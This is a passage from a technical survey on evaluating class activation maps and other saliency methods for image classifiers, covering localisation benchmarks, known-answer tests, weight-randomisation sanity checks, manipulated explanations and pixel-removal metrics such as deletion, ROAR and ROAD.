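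Selvaraju and colleagues also used the pointing game, which checks whether the highest point of a map falls on an object of the chosen class. They drew maps for the network's top five classes, and also counted a hit when the map for a class absent from the picture had a low peak. Grad-CAM scored 70.6%, and the older c-MWP method scored 60.3%. The pointing game does not test whether a map captures the full extent of the object, which is where class activation maps do worst. In a later test, the peak of the class activation map fell inside the box drawn around the object for 98% of the bird photographs and 89% of the ImageNet pictures.

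### Why the maps cover only part of the object

In *CAM Back Again*, Yasuki and Taki (2024) describe how global average pooling can favour small, distinctive parts. A channel that responds only to a bird's beak has a low average, so it needs a large weight to affect the class score. The map then multiplies that weight by the channel's unaveraged activations.

Suppose that one channel responds to a bird's beak and has the value 10 in a single cell of a 7 by 7 grid, while another has the value 10 in 20 cells, including that one. For each channel to add 1 to the class score, the first needs a weight of 4.9 and the second a weight of 0.245. In the class activation map, the first then adds 49 to its one cell, while the second adds 2.45 to each of its 20 cells. The map divides the score correctly between the channels, but a threshold at 20% of its maximum gives a bad box because it keeps only the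 beak.

Much of the work on localisation from 2016 to 2019 tried to make networks respond to more of the object. Five methods from this period became standard:

- Hide-and-Seek hides random patches of the training images.
- Adversarial complementary learning (ACoL) erases the highest-scoring region of a feature map, so that a second classifier has to learn from the rest.
- Self-produced guidance (SPG) trains extra branches on masks made from the network's own activations.
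- The attention-based dropout layer (ADL) erases strong regions without needing a second classifier.
- CutMix pastes patches from one training image into another and mixes their labels in proportion.

The best published accuracy, counting only predictions where both the class and the box were right, rose from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet and from 49.4% to 62.3% on the bird photographs.

### Ducks and water

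Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, argued that reported progress in weakly supervised localisation was mostly an illusion, and that image labels alone cannot determine where an object is. They treat each cell of a class activation map as a classifier for one patch of the picture. Training compares the average of these patch scores with the image label, so a patch scores highly if it is typical of pictures with that label, even if it is not part of the object, such as water in pictures of ducks.

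Their lemma makes this precise. Suppose a method scores each kind of patch $m$ by the true probability $P(\text{duck}\mid m)$ that a picture containing it has the label "duck". A threshold that separates duck from background perfectly exists if and only if

$$\frac{P(\text{duck}\mid m_{\text{object}})}{P(\text{duck}\mid m_{\text{background}})} \ge 1$$

for practically every pair of an object patch and a background patch. If every object patch scores at least as high as every background patch, a threshold fits between them. In the other direction, a threshold that works has all the object patches on one side and all the background patches on the other, so the ratio can't be below 1.

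For example, suppose the training pictures contain 4,000 patches of water, 3,000 of them in duck pictures, and 100 patches of webbed feet, 60 of them in duck pictures and the rest in goose pictures. Water scores 0.75 and feet score 0.6, so any threshold low enough to include the feet also includes the water. Adding pictures of lakes without ducks would help, while adding more duck pictures of the same kind would not. If the lake pictures add 6,000 patches of water, water's score falls to 0.3, and a threshold of 0.5 includes the feet but excludes the water.

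Choe and colleagues attribute the failure to duck pictures containing more water than feet. This explanation is incomplete because the ratio also depends on how common each patch is in other pictures. If webbed feet appeared only in duck pictures, they would score 1, and water could not score higher, however common it was in duck pictures.

Choe and colleagues conclude that no weakly supervised method can make a correct prediction in such a case. This goes further than their lemma, because a method can use assumptions that the labels don't contain, such as that an object has a continuous outline. The lemma does show that the missing information has to come from outside the labels. Choe and colleagues found that in practice it often came from the bounding boxes. Hide-and-Seek chose its threshold by looking at a few results, and other papers compared settings directly on the test images.

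### One protocol for all methods

Their protocol gives every method the same small amount of location data. Each dataset has a large training set with image labels only, a small set with boxes or outlines for choosing settings, and a separate test set. For ImageNet, they drew 18,532 boxes on 10,000 additional images, with ten images per class. For the bird dataset, they collected 1,000 new images, five per species. They also assembled a third dataset from 100 OpenImages classes, with outlines instead of boxes.

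The study tried 30 random settings for each combination of method, network and dataset, on three networks, which took about 9,000 GPU hours. It always evaluated the map of the correct class, so classification errors didn't count, and it used the best threshold for each method. Methods that erase strong regions tend to produce flatter maps, and at a fixed threshold a flatter map gives a larger box, so a method could seem to improve when only the spread of its map's values had changed.

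The table shows results on their revised measure. For ImageNet and the bird dataset, this is the share of correct boxes, averaged over IoU thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. For OpenImages, it is average precision over pixels.

| Method | ImageNet | Birds | OpenImages | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class activation map | 62.4 | 61.1 | 60.0 | 61.2 |
| Hide-and-Seek | 62.6 | 60.6 | 57.4 | 60.2 |
| ACoL | 61.2 | 60.0 | 56.3 | 59.2 |
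| SPG | 62.2 | 57.5 | 59.1 | 59.6 |
| ADL | 61.7 | 61.1 | 56.9 | 59.9 |
| CutMix | 62.2 | 60.8 | 59.4 | 60.9 |
| Trained on the small set with boxes or outlines | 64.0 | 80.2 | 71.5 | 71.9 |

None of the five later methods beat the original by a meaningful margin on average. With the first version of the measure, Hide-and-Seek and CutMix were ahead by only 0.2 and 0.1 points. The longer journal version, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020), put the class activation map first at 64.5, with the five methods 0.5 to 3.7 points behind.

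The last row of the table is a few-shot baseline, a network trained on the few pictures that the other methods used to choose their settings. It did far better than those methods on birds and OpenImages, and slightly better on ImageNet. The first version of this baseline had no separate images for choosing its own settings. The journal version corrected this, and the baseline still scored 72.3. When a few boxes per class are available and the goal is to find objects, training on them is therefore the better choice.

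A second baseline placed a round blob in the middle of every picture. With the best threshold, its box was correct for 59.7% of the bird photographs at an IoU of 0.5, because photographers tend to centre the bird. The original bird experiment's 41.0% is above the chance level of 5.5% but below this baseline, although that experiment used a fixed threshold rather than the best one.

The journal version also tested pixel-level saliency methods on localisation, after blurring their maps. On OpenImages, class activation maps reached an average precision of 60.5%. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a black image to the real one, reached 57.5%. Plain input gradients reached 54.8%, guided backpropagation 54.2%, and the central blob 46.7%.

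### Choosing settings without drawn boxes

Choe's protocol still needs thousands of hand-drawn boxes, and it uses the test boxes to find the best threshold. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues, 2024) avoids both by using automatic boxes. An existing model proposes boxes for each validation image, and the peak of a classifier's class activation map helps select one. Researchers use the selected boxes to choose the settings and a single threshold, which they then apply to the test images.

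The paper compares three sources of boxes. Selective Search, which merges similar neighbouring regions and needs no training, gave poor boxes, and the models chosen with them did badly. A region proposal network and CLIP gave much better ones. For CLIP, the box surrounds the largest bright region of its map for the class name, so this version needs no proposals. The region proposal network had learned from boxes people drew in other datasets, so that version still uses human boxes indirectly.

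The table shows the share of correct boxes at an IoU of 0.5, with the settings and threshold chosen on validation images. SCM (2022) and SAT (2023) are transformer methods.

| Method | Network | Birds, drawn boxes | Birds, CLIP boxes | ImageNet, drawn boxes | ImageNet, CLIP boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class activation map | ResNet-50 | 69.2% | 68.0% | 63.9% | 63.9% |
| Hide-and-Seek | ResNet-50 | 74.7% | 73.2% | 63.9% | 63.1% |
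| ACoL | ResNet-50 | 73.5% | 72.2% | 63.5% | 62.8% |
| ADL | ResNet-50 | 72.7% | 74.7% | 65.2% | 65.0% |
| SCM | transformer | 90.3% | 92.2% | 61.8% | 61.4% |
| SAT | transformer | 90.9% | 89.9% | 69.5% | 69.1% |

The automatic boxes worked about as well as the drawn ones, but the results were much worse without any boxes. When Murtaza and colleagues chose the model by its classification accuracy and set the threshold automatically from each map, the class activation map's score fell to 29.4% on birds and 46.8% on ImageNet. This supports Choe's argument that the labels lack information needed to locate objects, and that earlier benchmarks had supplied it without saying so.

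Choe's finding about the older methods holds on ImageNet but not on birds, where three of them beat the class activation map by about four to seven points. The transformers show that real progress is possible, but they also have a different architecture, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the method from that of the network.

Murtaza and colleagues also warn that counting boxes above a fixed IoU can be misleading. On ImageNet, the class activation map had slightly more boxes above 0.5 than Hide-and-Seek (64.1% against 63.8%), but its average IoU was lower (57.9% against 58.5%). They recommend reporting the average.

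### Newer networks and finer maps

Yasuki and Taki improved localisation by changing only the network. They used RepLKNet, a convolutional network with filters of up to 31 by 31 cells. Its ordinary class activation maps gave correct boxes for 91.0% of the bird photographs, against 73.2% for a ResNet. Twelve other trainings of RepLKNet scored between 55.6% and 87.5%, so the result depends strongly on training.

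The better networks had feature maps that already covered the whole bird, so the choice of weights mattered less. Wide receptive fields probably didn't cause the higher scores. Among the RepLKNet models, those with larger receptive fields tended to score lower, and SLaK, which has even wider filters, still highlighted only parts of the bird. A high score on birds doesn't guarantee one elsewhere. Maps built only from RepLKNet's positive weights scored 79.0% on birds and 60.1% on ImageNet.

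*Region-CAM* (Cai and Abhayaratne, 2025) changes how the map is computed and leaves the network unchanged. It sums the positive gradients at each position in several layers, without multiplying them by the activations. It then clusters positions with similar features and gives each position its cluster's average value, starting with a deep layer and moving to shallower ones. Shallow layers have finer grids, so the clusters follow the edges of objects.

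With Region-CAM on an unmodified VGG-16, the top guess had both the right class and a correct box for 51.7% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 47.2% for LayerCAM and 43.6% for Grad-CAM. Without averaging over clusters, Region-CAM scored 43.1%, so its whole advantage comes from that step. Its regions also matched hand-drawn object regions better than class activation maps did on the Pascal VOC training images, with a mean IoU of 60.1% against 46.5%.

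### Why overlap is not faithfulness

A localisation score measures how well a map matches the object, but a map can match the object without being faithful to the evidence the network used, because a classifier can rely on the background. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, give the example of a network that recognises cars by the highway behind them. Ordinary training does not prevent this if cars and highways usually appear together. A faithful map for that network would highlight the road and get a low IoU, while a map that always outlined the car would get a high IoU and hide the network's reliance on the road.

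Maps can score well on these benchmarks without showing the evidence for a particular class. Yasuki and Taki got their best bird score, 93.6%, from the first principal component of RepLKNet's feature maps, which doesn't depend on the class. In another network, ConvNeXt, they built one map from only the channels with positive weights for the species and another from only those with negative weights. The two maps located birds almost equally well, scoring 67.3% and 66.6%, even though the classifier weights their channels in opposite directions.

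In Choe's first experiments, the VGG network with the best settings for locating birds drew correct boxes for 71.1% of them but named the right species for only 26.8%. The few-shot baseline, which performed best in the comparison, doesn't explain a classifier.

Some changes that improve localisation make a map less informative about the network. Region-CAM's averaging is based on the assumption that neighbouring pixels with similar features belong together. This is usually true of objects, but a classifier may use only part of one, such as a bird's beak. Cai and Abhayaratne acknowledge that localisation and explanation are different aims, and that maps designed for explanation may highlight background. Selvaraju and colleagues tested faithfulness separately from localisation, by comparing their maps with the effect of covering parts of the image.

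Localisation scores are still the right test when the goal is to find objects, for example to crop photographs or prepare training data for a segmentation model. They can also show whether a map highlights the object of the chosen class in a picture that contains several classes. A low score is worth investigating, because either the map is poor or the network relies on something outside the object. The score can't distinguish these explanations, even when the reference is a radiologist's outline of a disease instead of a box around a bird. Overlap is evidence of faithfulness only when the researcher knows independently which region the network had to use.

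## Tests in which the right answer is known

Some researchers arrange the network or the task so that they know beforehand which parts of an image the classifier can use. For example, if they cut a network's connections to part of the image, any heat the map shows there is an error.

### A network blind to the bottom of the image

Taimeskhanov and colleagues trained a version of VGG-16 on ImageNet so that the bottom 54 rows of pixels in a 224-pixel image, 24% of the picture, could not affect its output. The network's last feature maps have 14 by 14 cells, and its first fully connected layer has a separate weight for every cell of every channel. They fixed the weights for the bottom nine rows of cells at zero throughout training. The excluded band covers less of the image than those nine rows because the receptive fields of the five rows above extend into the lower part of the image.

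The masked network's top five predictions included the right class for 87.0% of the validation images, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the mask. Its top prediction was right for 66.5%, down from 71.5%. The researchers attribute the small drop to people's tendency to center the subject in photographs.

They then made 200 test images, each showing two animals of the same class, with one of them in the blind band. Half of the images join the top of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom strip of another. DALL-E 3 generated the other half from prompts for one animal stacked on top of another.

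For each heatmap, they divided the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squared values) of the blind band by that of the whole map. A correct map scores 0. A map with the same value everywhere would score 49%, because the square root of 54/224 is 0.49. The table gives the averages for the predicted class. Opti-CAM searches for the channel weights that maximize the class score when the map masks the image.

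| Method | Joined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |

Every method that gives each channel a single weight for all its cells highlighted regions that could not affect the network's output. Eigen-CAM did about as badly as a uniform map, which makes sense because it ignores the classifier. The other methods would probably make smaller errors on ordinary photographs, because these test images place a second animal of the right class where a mistaken map would highlight it.

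HiResCAM, which multiplies gradients and activations cell by cell, left the band dark, but it also left the rows above the band dark. Its map was correct for the cells, but when enlarged it was blank over 61% of the image. The enlarged map was wrong about more than half of that blank area, where the network can use the pixels because they lie within the receptive fields of the cells it reads.

The paper also has a theorem about a much simpler network, with one convolutional layer, max pooling and one linear layer that has a separate weight for each position. All the weights are random, except that those for the lower half of the grid are zero. By the theorem, if there are more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected value in a cell is above a positive number proportional to the L2 norm of the image patch under that cell. This holds even in the lower half, which the network ignores, so on average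 the map is positive wherever the image is not black.

Grad-CAM's averaged weight for a channel is random and as likely to be negative as positive, so the same is true of a cell's value before clipping. Clipping removes the negative values, which leaves an average above zero. The theorem shows that Grad-CAM gives no information about where the network is blind. It does not predict how large the error will be in a trained network; the evidence for that comes from the experiment.

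### Measuring the distance from the right answer

Draelos and Carin used their own versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, which have no GAP and whose last step gives the answer directly. They started with convolutional layers pretrained on ImageNet, then trained the networks on the image labels of 7,087 Pascal VOC photographs.

The researchers took the cells' exact contributions to the class score as the correct map and measured the L2 distance of each method's map from it. HiResCAM's distance was zero for all 20 classes by definition, because its formula computes these contributions. Grad-CAM's average distance on the ResNet ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes, so its maps differ from the exact contributions in trained networks as well as in constructed examples. Without a reference point such as the distance of a random map, it's hard to say whether 3.03 is large.

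Draelos and Carin also compared the maps with hand-drawn outlines on 1,449 validation images, choosing the best threshold for each method, class and network. Grad-CAM had a higher mean IoU than HiResCAM, at 31.8% against 29.1% on the ResNet and 29.4% against 28.9% on the DenseNet. The less faithful method therefore matched the objects better, so higher overlap does not always mean greater faithfulness. They take HiResCAM's low IoU as a sign that the networks relied partly on the background. That is possible, but a coarse grid and a focus on small parts of the object would also lower the IoU.

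People saw the same difference. The researchers showed 42 paid workers the Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps side by side for 250 image-class pairs, without naming the methods, and collected 3,750 answers. More workers judged Grad-CAM's map to be bigger for 16 of the 20 classes, smoother or rounder for all 20, and more focused on the object for 18. For dogs, 71% of the answers called Grad-CAM's map bigger and 14% called HiResCAM's bigger. Potted plants were the clearest exception, with 22% for Grad-CAM and 68% for HiResCAM.

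Draelos and Carin suggest that averaging the gradients makes the map spread over more of the object, because it gives too much weight to channels that happen to cover it. Someone who judges maps by how well they cover the object would therefore tend to choose the wrong method. In some chest CT scans, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall as a network's evidence for lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

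### Why a GAP network escapes this error

Both experiments needed a network in which each position has its own weight. Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that most classifiers since ResNet have a single linear layer, as in their theorem. However, ResNet averages each feature map before that layer, so each channel has the same weight in every cell. Setting that weight to zero removes the channel's contribution from every cell, so no choice of final weights can exclude only the bottom rows from the score. Any nonzero value in the class activation map is part of the score.

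The error can return if an operation comes between the feature maps and the average. Suppose a channel has the value 1 in a top cell and 3 in a bottom cell, its weight for the class is 4, and a mask sets the bottom cell to zero before the average. The score is 4 × (1 + 0)/2 = 2. A class activation map computed after the mask has the values 4 and 0, which is correct. For Grad-CAM computed before the mask, the gradients are 2 and 0, their average is 1, and the map has the values 1 and 3, so the brighter cell is the one that has no effect on the score. An ordinary ResNet or DenseNet has nothing between the last feature maps and the average, so the objection does not apply.

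HiResCAM's blank area points to a different problem, which does affect GAP networks. The arithmetic applies to the cells of the last feature map, but a viewer wants to know about the pixels of the image.

### Which pixels a cell reflects

A cell's receptive field only limits which pixels can influence it. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, studied how that influence is distributed within the field. They measured a pixel's influence by the gradient of the cell's value with respect to the pixel. In a stack of layers with 2-wide filters whose weights are all 1, the gradient equals the number of paths from the pixel to the cell. Along one dimension, two layers give the counts 1, 2 and 1, and four layers give 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1.

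With more layers, the counts approach a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve. For $n$ layers of filters $k$ pixels wide, its standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

while the full receptive field is $n(k-1)+1$ pixels wide. Twenty layers of 3-wide filters have a receptive field of 41 pixels and a standard deviation of 3.7, so about 95% of the influence along one dimension falls within the middle 15 pixels. With 100 layers, the receptive field is 201 pixels wide and the same share falls within about 33. The region that matters in practice, the effective receptive field, therefore takes up a smaller share of the theoretical one as a network gets deeper. In simulated networks, its width grew roughly with the square root of the depth, as the formula predicts.

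This helps heatmaps, because a cell mostly reflects pixels near its own position, though the area it reflects can still extend far beyond the cell. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field*, measured the gradients of the central cell in the last 7 by 7 grid of several ResNets, averaged them over many bird photographs and fitted a Gaussian to the result. For ResNet-50, the standard deviation was about 65 pixels horizontally and 62 vertically, in images 224 pixels wide.

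The heatmap places that cell on a square of 32 by 32 pixels. The fitted curve puts only about 5% of the cell's total sensitivity within the image in this square, compared with 2% if the sensitivity were spread evenly. The 96 by 96 pixel block around it contains about 36%. These shares are rough because the fit is imperfect and a gradient measures sensitivity, not contribution. Still, they suggest that a bright cell in a ResNet-50 heatmap marks a broad neighbourhood rather than the square it covers.

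*Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022) reports a similar result for ResNet-101 on images enlarged to 1,024 pixels, with 99% of the pixel contributions lying within a central area of about 23% of the image. That area is a square almost 500 pixels wide, more than twice the width of the images these networks usually take, although the paper calls it small. For RepLKNet-31, the network with very wide filters that did so well at locating birds, the area was 98.6% of the image.

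These measurements average over many images, and the result for a single image can be quite different. *FAME* (Zhang and Günther, 2026) examined single images by changing each one in small steps, guided by the gradient, until the activations in one cell moved towards zero. The pixels that changed most, after some blurring, are the ones the cell depends on. In a photograph of a bear, some cells of a ResNet-101 depended on a limited part, such as the head or an ear, while others depended on much of the body and the background, well outside their own square.

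Zhang and Günther also compared face recognition networks. In the shallowest one, each cell depended mainly on the part of the face under it. In two deeper ones, cells in the top row depended on the centre of the face. They conclude that class activation maps are unreliable for deep networks because enlarging the grid puts the evidence in the wrong place.

Their evidence consists of example pictures, and they don't measure how far the influence shifts on average. Their procedure also finds the easiest way to silence a cell, which may involve pixels that did little to activate it. Depth doesn't seem to be the deciding factor in general, either. Kim and Choi measured the widest spread in ResNet-34, at about 96 pixels, compared with about 60 in both ResNet-101 and ResNet-152. Still, the basic finding is hard to dismiss, because the gradient measurements, which use a different procedure, also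 show that cells depend on pixels far outside their squares.

Zhang and Günther also trace the class score back to the pixels in this way. On ImageNet, the resulting maps had an IoU of 46.1% with the objects at a threshold of 0.3, compared with 38.8% for Grad-CAM. HiResCAM scored the same as Grad-CAM because the two methods are mathematically equivalent on a GAP network. HiResCAM changes only the formula used within the grid, so it cannot correct errors that arise in mapping the grid to the image.

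### Randomising the weights and the labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test that doesn't require knowing the correct map. The test replaces the network's learned weights with random ones and checks whether the map changes. If it stays the same, it cannot have depended on what the network learned.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced the weights of an Inception v3, a GAP network trained on ImageNet, with random values one block at a time from the output down to the input, and compared the new maps with the original. Input gradients and Grad-CAM changed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed almost the same even when all the weights were random. With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the bird in the test picture remained visible, but the signs of the values were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers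 were random. The bird probably remained visible because both methods multiply by the image, so its outlines show through whatever the gradient is.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on small images of digits and clothing after shuffling all the labels, so the networks had to memorise the answers. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed again, and the Grad-CAM maps became more fragmented. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. The researchers compare such methods to an edge detector, which finds outlines in any picture without using a model.

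Passing is a weak result for a class activation map because the final weights are part of its formula, so randomizing them must change the map. The size of the change matters more, and the evidence on that is less favourable. On one of the measures, the structural similarity index (SSIM), which scores how alike two pictures are in small patches, Grad-CAM's maps stayed as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

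The formula suggests why. If the final weights are random with an average of zero, the size of a cell's value is typically proportional to the length (Euclidean norm) of its activation vector. A cell on the object with a length of 10 will usually have a value about five times as large in magnitude as a background cell with a length of 2. The object therefore tends to stand out for almost any weights, or to disappear if its values are negative and are clipped to zero. So a class activation map partly shows where the network is active.

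In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) make a related argument for ReLU networks in general and conclude that a faithful map should not change completely when weights are randomised. They prove that under random weights, a group of weak activations rarely outweighs a group of strong ones. The probability is about 6% when the groups are equal in size and the strong activations are at least five times larger. Skip connections add to the effect. Class scores before and after randomising one layer of a ResNet-34 were clearly correlated, because most of the signal went around the layer.

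Binder and colleagues also object that the randomisation test rewards noise. SSIM is lowest when two maps are unrelated, so a method that produced random speckles would get the best score. This favours input gradients, which look like noise in deep networks. They also replaced the highest-scoring patches of 1,000 ImageNet images with blurred copies and recorded how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation, which fails the randomisation test, did much better on this measure than input gradients, which pass the test. They accept that a map should depend on the weights, but recommend using the randomisation test only as a yes-or-no check, not to rank methods.

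Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, question even the verdict on guided backpropagation. They argue that the choice of images distorts the test. If a picture contains one centred object, a good map of the trained network highlights that object, but the map of a random network that responds to any visible structure may highlight it too. The two maps then agree even though the method is sound.

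To avoid this, they designed tasks with a known answer. In one, each picture combined a small photograph from a first group of classes, such as "espresso", with one from a second group, such as "baboon". The correct label was always the class from the first group, so an accurate network had to use that photograph and ignore the other. They trained a ResNet-18 to 77% accuracy on this task. In their examples, guided backpropagation highlighted only the relevant photograph for the trained network, but both photographs for a random network. The same happened on digits with an added shape, where one network had learned to name the digit and another the shape.

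The evidence consists of examples rather than measurements and does not cover Grad-CAM. It shows that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. The result does not answer the older complaint that the method's maps hardly differ between two classes in the same network, because the new tasks compare networks rather than classes. The division that Adebayo and colleagues found has held up elsewhere. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), all the methods that leave the backward pass unaltered responded to random weights.

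### Changing the map while keeping the predictions

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, asked the reverse question, whether a map can change while the network's behaviour stays the same. They were concerned that if a regulator checked a model for bias by looking at its explanations, a developer could alter the explanations instead of removing the bias.

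The researchers continued training three ImageNet classifiers with an extra penalty on the heatmaps. One version pulled every map towards the border of the picture. Others lowered the values of the pixels that had ranked highest, or moved the map's centre of mass. The last tried to swap the maps of "African elephant" and "firetruck" in pictures that contained both. The table shows the results for the two GAP networks when the penalty used Grad-CAM. The success rates depend on cut-offs the researchers chose, and the swap has a separate rate for each class.

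| Change to the maps | ResNet-50: success | ResNet-50: top-1 accuracy | DenseNet-121: success | DenseNet-121: top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.1% | – | 74.4% |
| Highlight the frame | 97.3% | 74.2% | 81.8% | 73.7% |
| Suppress the top pixels | 99.9% | 74.7% | 98.3% | 73.1% |
| Move the centre of mass | 67.3% | 74.7% | 72.7% | 72.4% |
| Swap two classes | 76.0% and 87.5% | 75.9% | 4.0% and 0.0% | 71.7% |

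Accuracy fell by at most 2.7 points, and the altered maps also appeared on validation images that the training had not used. Adding small random changes to the weights did not reveal the manipulation. Only the swap on DenseNet-121 failed. Grad-CAM had passed the randomisation tests, so a method that passes them can still be manipulated in this way.

The new maps would be correct if the new training had changed what the networks used. Heo and colleagues checked this on the DenseNet-121 trained to suppress the top pixels in its map, by disturbing image regions in order of importance. When the original network's map set the order, the predictions of the original and altered networks were damaged by almost exactly the same amount. The order from the altered network's map did less damage than a random order. The altered network therefore still relied on the old regions, and its new map pointed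 away from them.

This is consistent with the proof that a class activation map adds up to the score. Heo and colleagues explain their results by the fact that gradients can change while predictions stay the same. In a GAP network, the gradients at the last grid are the final weights, so the explanation has to be more specific, and there are two ways the results could arise.

Training can make heatmaps misleading in two ways. If it creates a channel that is active along the frame of every picture and has the same large weight for all 1,000 classes, every heatmap shows a bright frame, but the probabilities stay the same because every class score shifts equally. A contrast map would remove the bright frame. Training can also use the wide receptive fields, which let cells near the frame carry information about an object in the middle. The evidence can then move to the edge of the grid although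 the pixels that matter stay where they were, and a contrast map would not reveal the move.

The experiment does not separate the two. Because it involved deliberate tampering, it also gives no estimate of how often ordinary training produces a misleading map. But it does mean that accuracy and a plausible heatmap together are not enough to justify trusting a network from a developer with a reason to hide something.

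## Tests that remove or restore the highlighted region

Heo and colleagues showed that their manipulated heatmaps were misleading by altering image regions in order of importance and measuring how much the predictions worsened. The same procedure works on any network, even when nobody knows the right answer beforehand. These removal tests are a common way to compare saliency methods, but their scores also depend on the shape of the map and on what replaces the removed pixels.

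### Deletion and insertion curves

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) defined the two best-known tests, deletion and insertion. Deletion starts with the whole image, removes pixels from the most to the least important according to the map, and records the probability of the predicted class at each step. The score is the area under this curve, and lower is better. Insertion starts with a blurred copy and restores the pixels in the same order. Its score is also the area under the curve, but higher is better.

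A steep fall in the deletion curve suggests that a map is faithful, because removing the cause of a prediction should change the prediction. If the map ranks irrelevant pixels first, the probability stays high until the important ones are removed. The test does not use hand-drawn boxes, so a map that highlights the road behind a car can still score well if the network relies on the road.

Suppose a network assigns a probability of 0.9 to "dog" for an image divided into four patches. One map ranks the dog's head first and a patch of empty lawn last. Another ranks the patches in the opposite order.

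| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head first | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.275 |
| Lawn first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.700 |

Each step removes a quarter of the image, so the area under the curve for that step is a quarter of the average of the probabilities before and after it. The head-first map's deletion score is therefore 0.25 × (0.6 + 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.1) = 0.275. If insertion filled the missing regions in the same way, the head-first map's insertion curve would be the second row read backwards, with a score of 0.7.

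The score depends only on how the map ranks the pixels, so changing the map's values without changing the ranking has no effect. It can also underrate a correct map. If the head and the body are each enough for a probability of 0.9, removing only the head leaves the probability unchanged, even though the network used the head.

Petsiuk and colleagues filled deleted regions with a constant colour, because a good classifier can often infer the content of a small blurred region from its surroundings. For insertion they preferred to start from a blurred image, because a restored region with sharp oval edges on a plain canvas might be classified as a balloon.

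*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) varied the grid size of one saliency method on 1,000 ImageNet images. Sharper maps did better on deletion, and more spread-out maps did better on insertion. The paper argues that deletion is the better test because its early steps stay close to the original image.

### Retraining on the masked images

Grey holes in a photograph may lower the probability a network assigns to a class because evidence is missing or because the network was trained only on whole photographs. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) addresses this with a procedure called remove and retrain (ROAR). Researchers remove the top-ranked pixels from the images, train a new network on the altered images, and measure its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on images with holes, a fall in accuracy means that the removed pixels held information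 that the rest of the image lacks. The paper repeated each training run five times.

However, ROAR tests a retrained network instead of the original. The retrained network may learn from pixels that the original ignored, so its accuracy can stay high even if the map correctly showed which pixels the original used. The benchmark paper notes that when several inputs carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed.

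Blurry maps also have an advantage. On the small CIFAR-10 photographs, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that Grad-CAM did slightly better on ROAR than the paper's own method, InputIBA, but the two performed similarly after the researchers smoothed InputIBA's maps.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023) point out in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that processing a map without using the network or the data cannot add information about the network. Yet such processing often improved ROAR scores, and blurrier maps scored better on three image collections. An enlarged class activation map is always blurry, so a good ROAR score is weak evidence that Grad-CAM is more faithful than a detailed pixel map.

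Retraining can also distort the test, because the position or shape of the removed region can reveal the class. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a network that classifies whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, so removal leaves a hole on that side. The retrained network learns the class from the position of the hole, so its accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score. On CIFAR-10, a network trained only on one method's masks, without any image content, reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% on full images.

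### Filling the holes

Rong and colleagues' remove and debias (ROAD) method makes the removed pixels hard to detect. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its neighbours, plus a little random noise. The four direct neighbours have a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each. If the direct neighbours are all 0.6 and the diagonal ones all 0.3, the new value before noise is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. When neighbours are missing too, the software solves the equations for all the missing pixels together.

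To test the filling, they ranked eight saliency methods by removing the most important pixels first, and again by removing the least important first. With a fixed fill colour and retraining, the two rankings were unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.01. With the new filling, the correlation was 0.61. The rankings with and without retraining also agreed closely (0.84 for one order of removal and 0.94 for the other), so ROAD skips retraining. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

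A common version of the ROAD score is the average gap between the two curves. In the dog example, the gaps after one, two and three patches are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, which average 0.57.

All eight methods were variants of integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, which work at the level of pixels. Removing the region a class activation map highlights takes out large blocks of pixels. Averaging from the edges fills a large hole with a smooth patch, which a network could probably still recognise as artificial. Song and colleagues also found that ROAD favours blurry maps.

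### Average Drop and Fake-CAM

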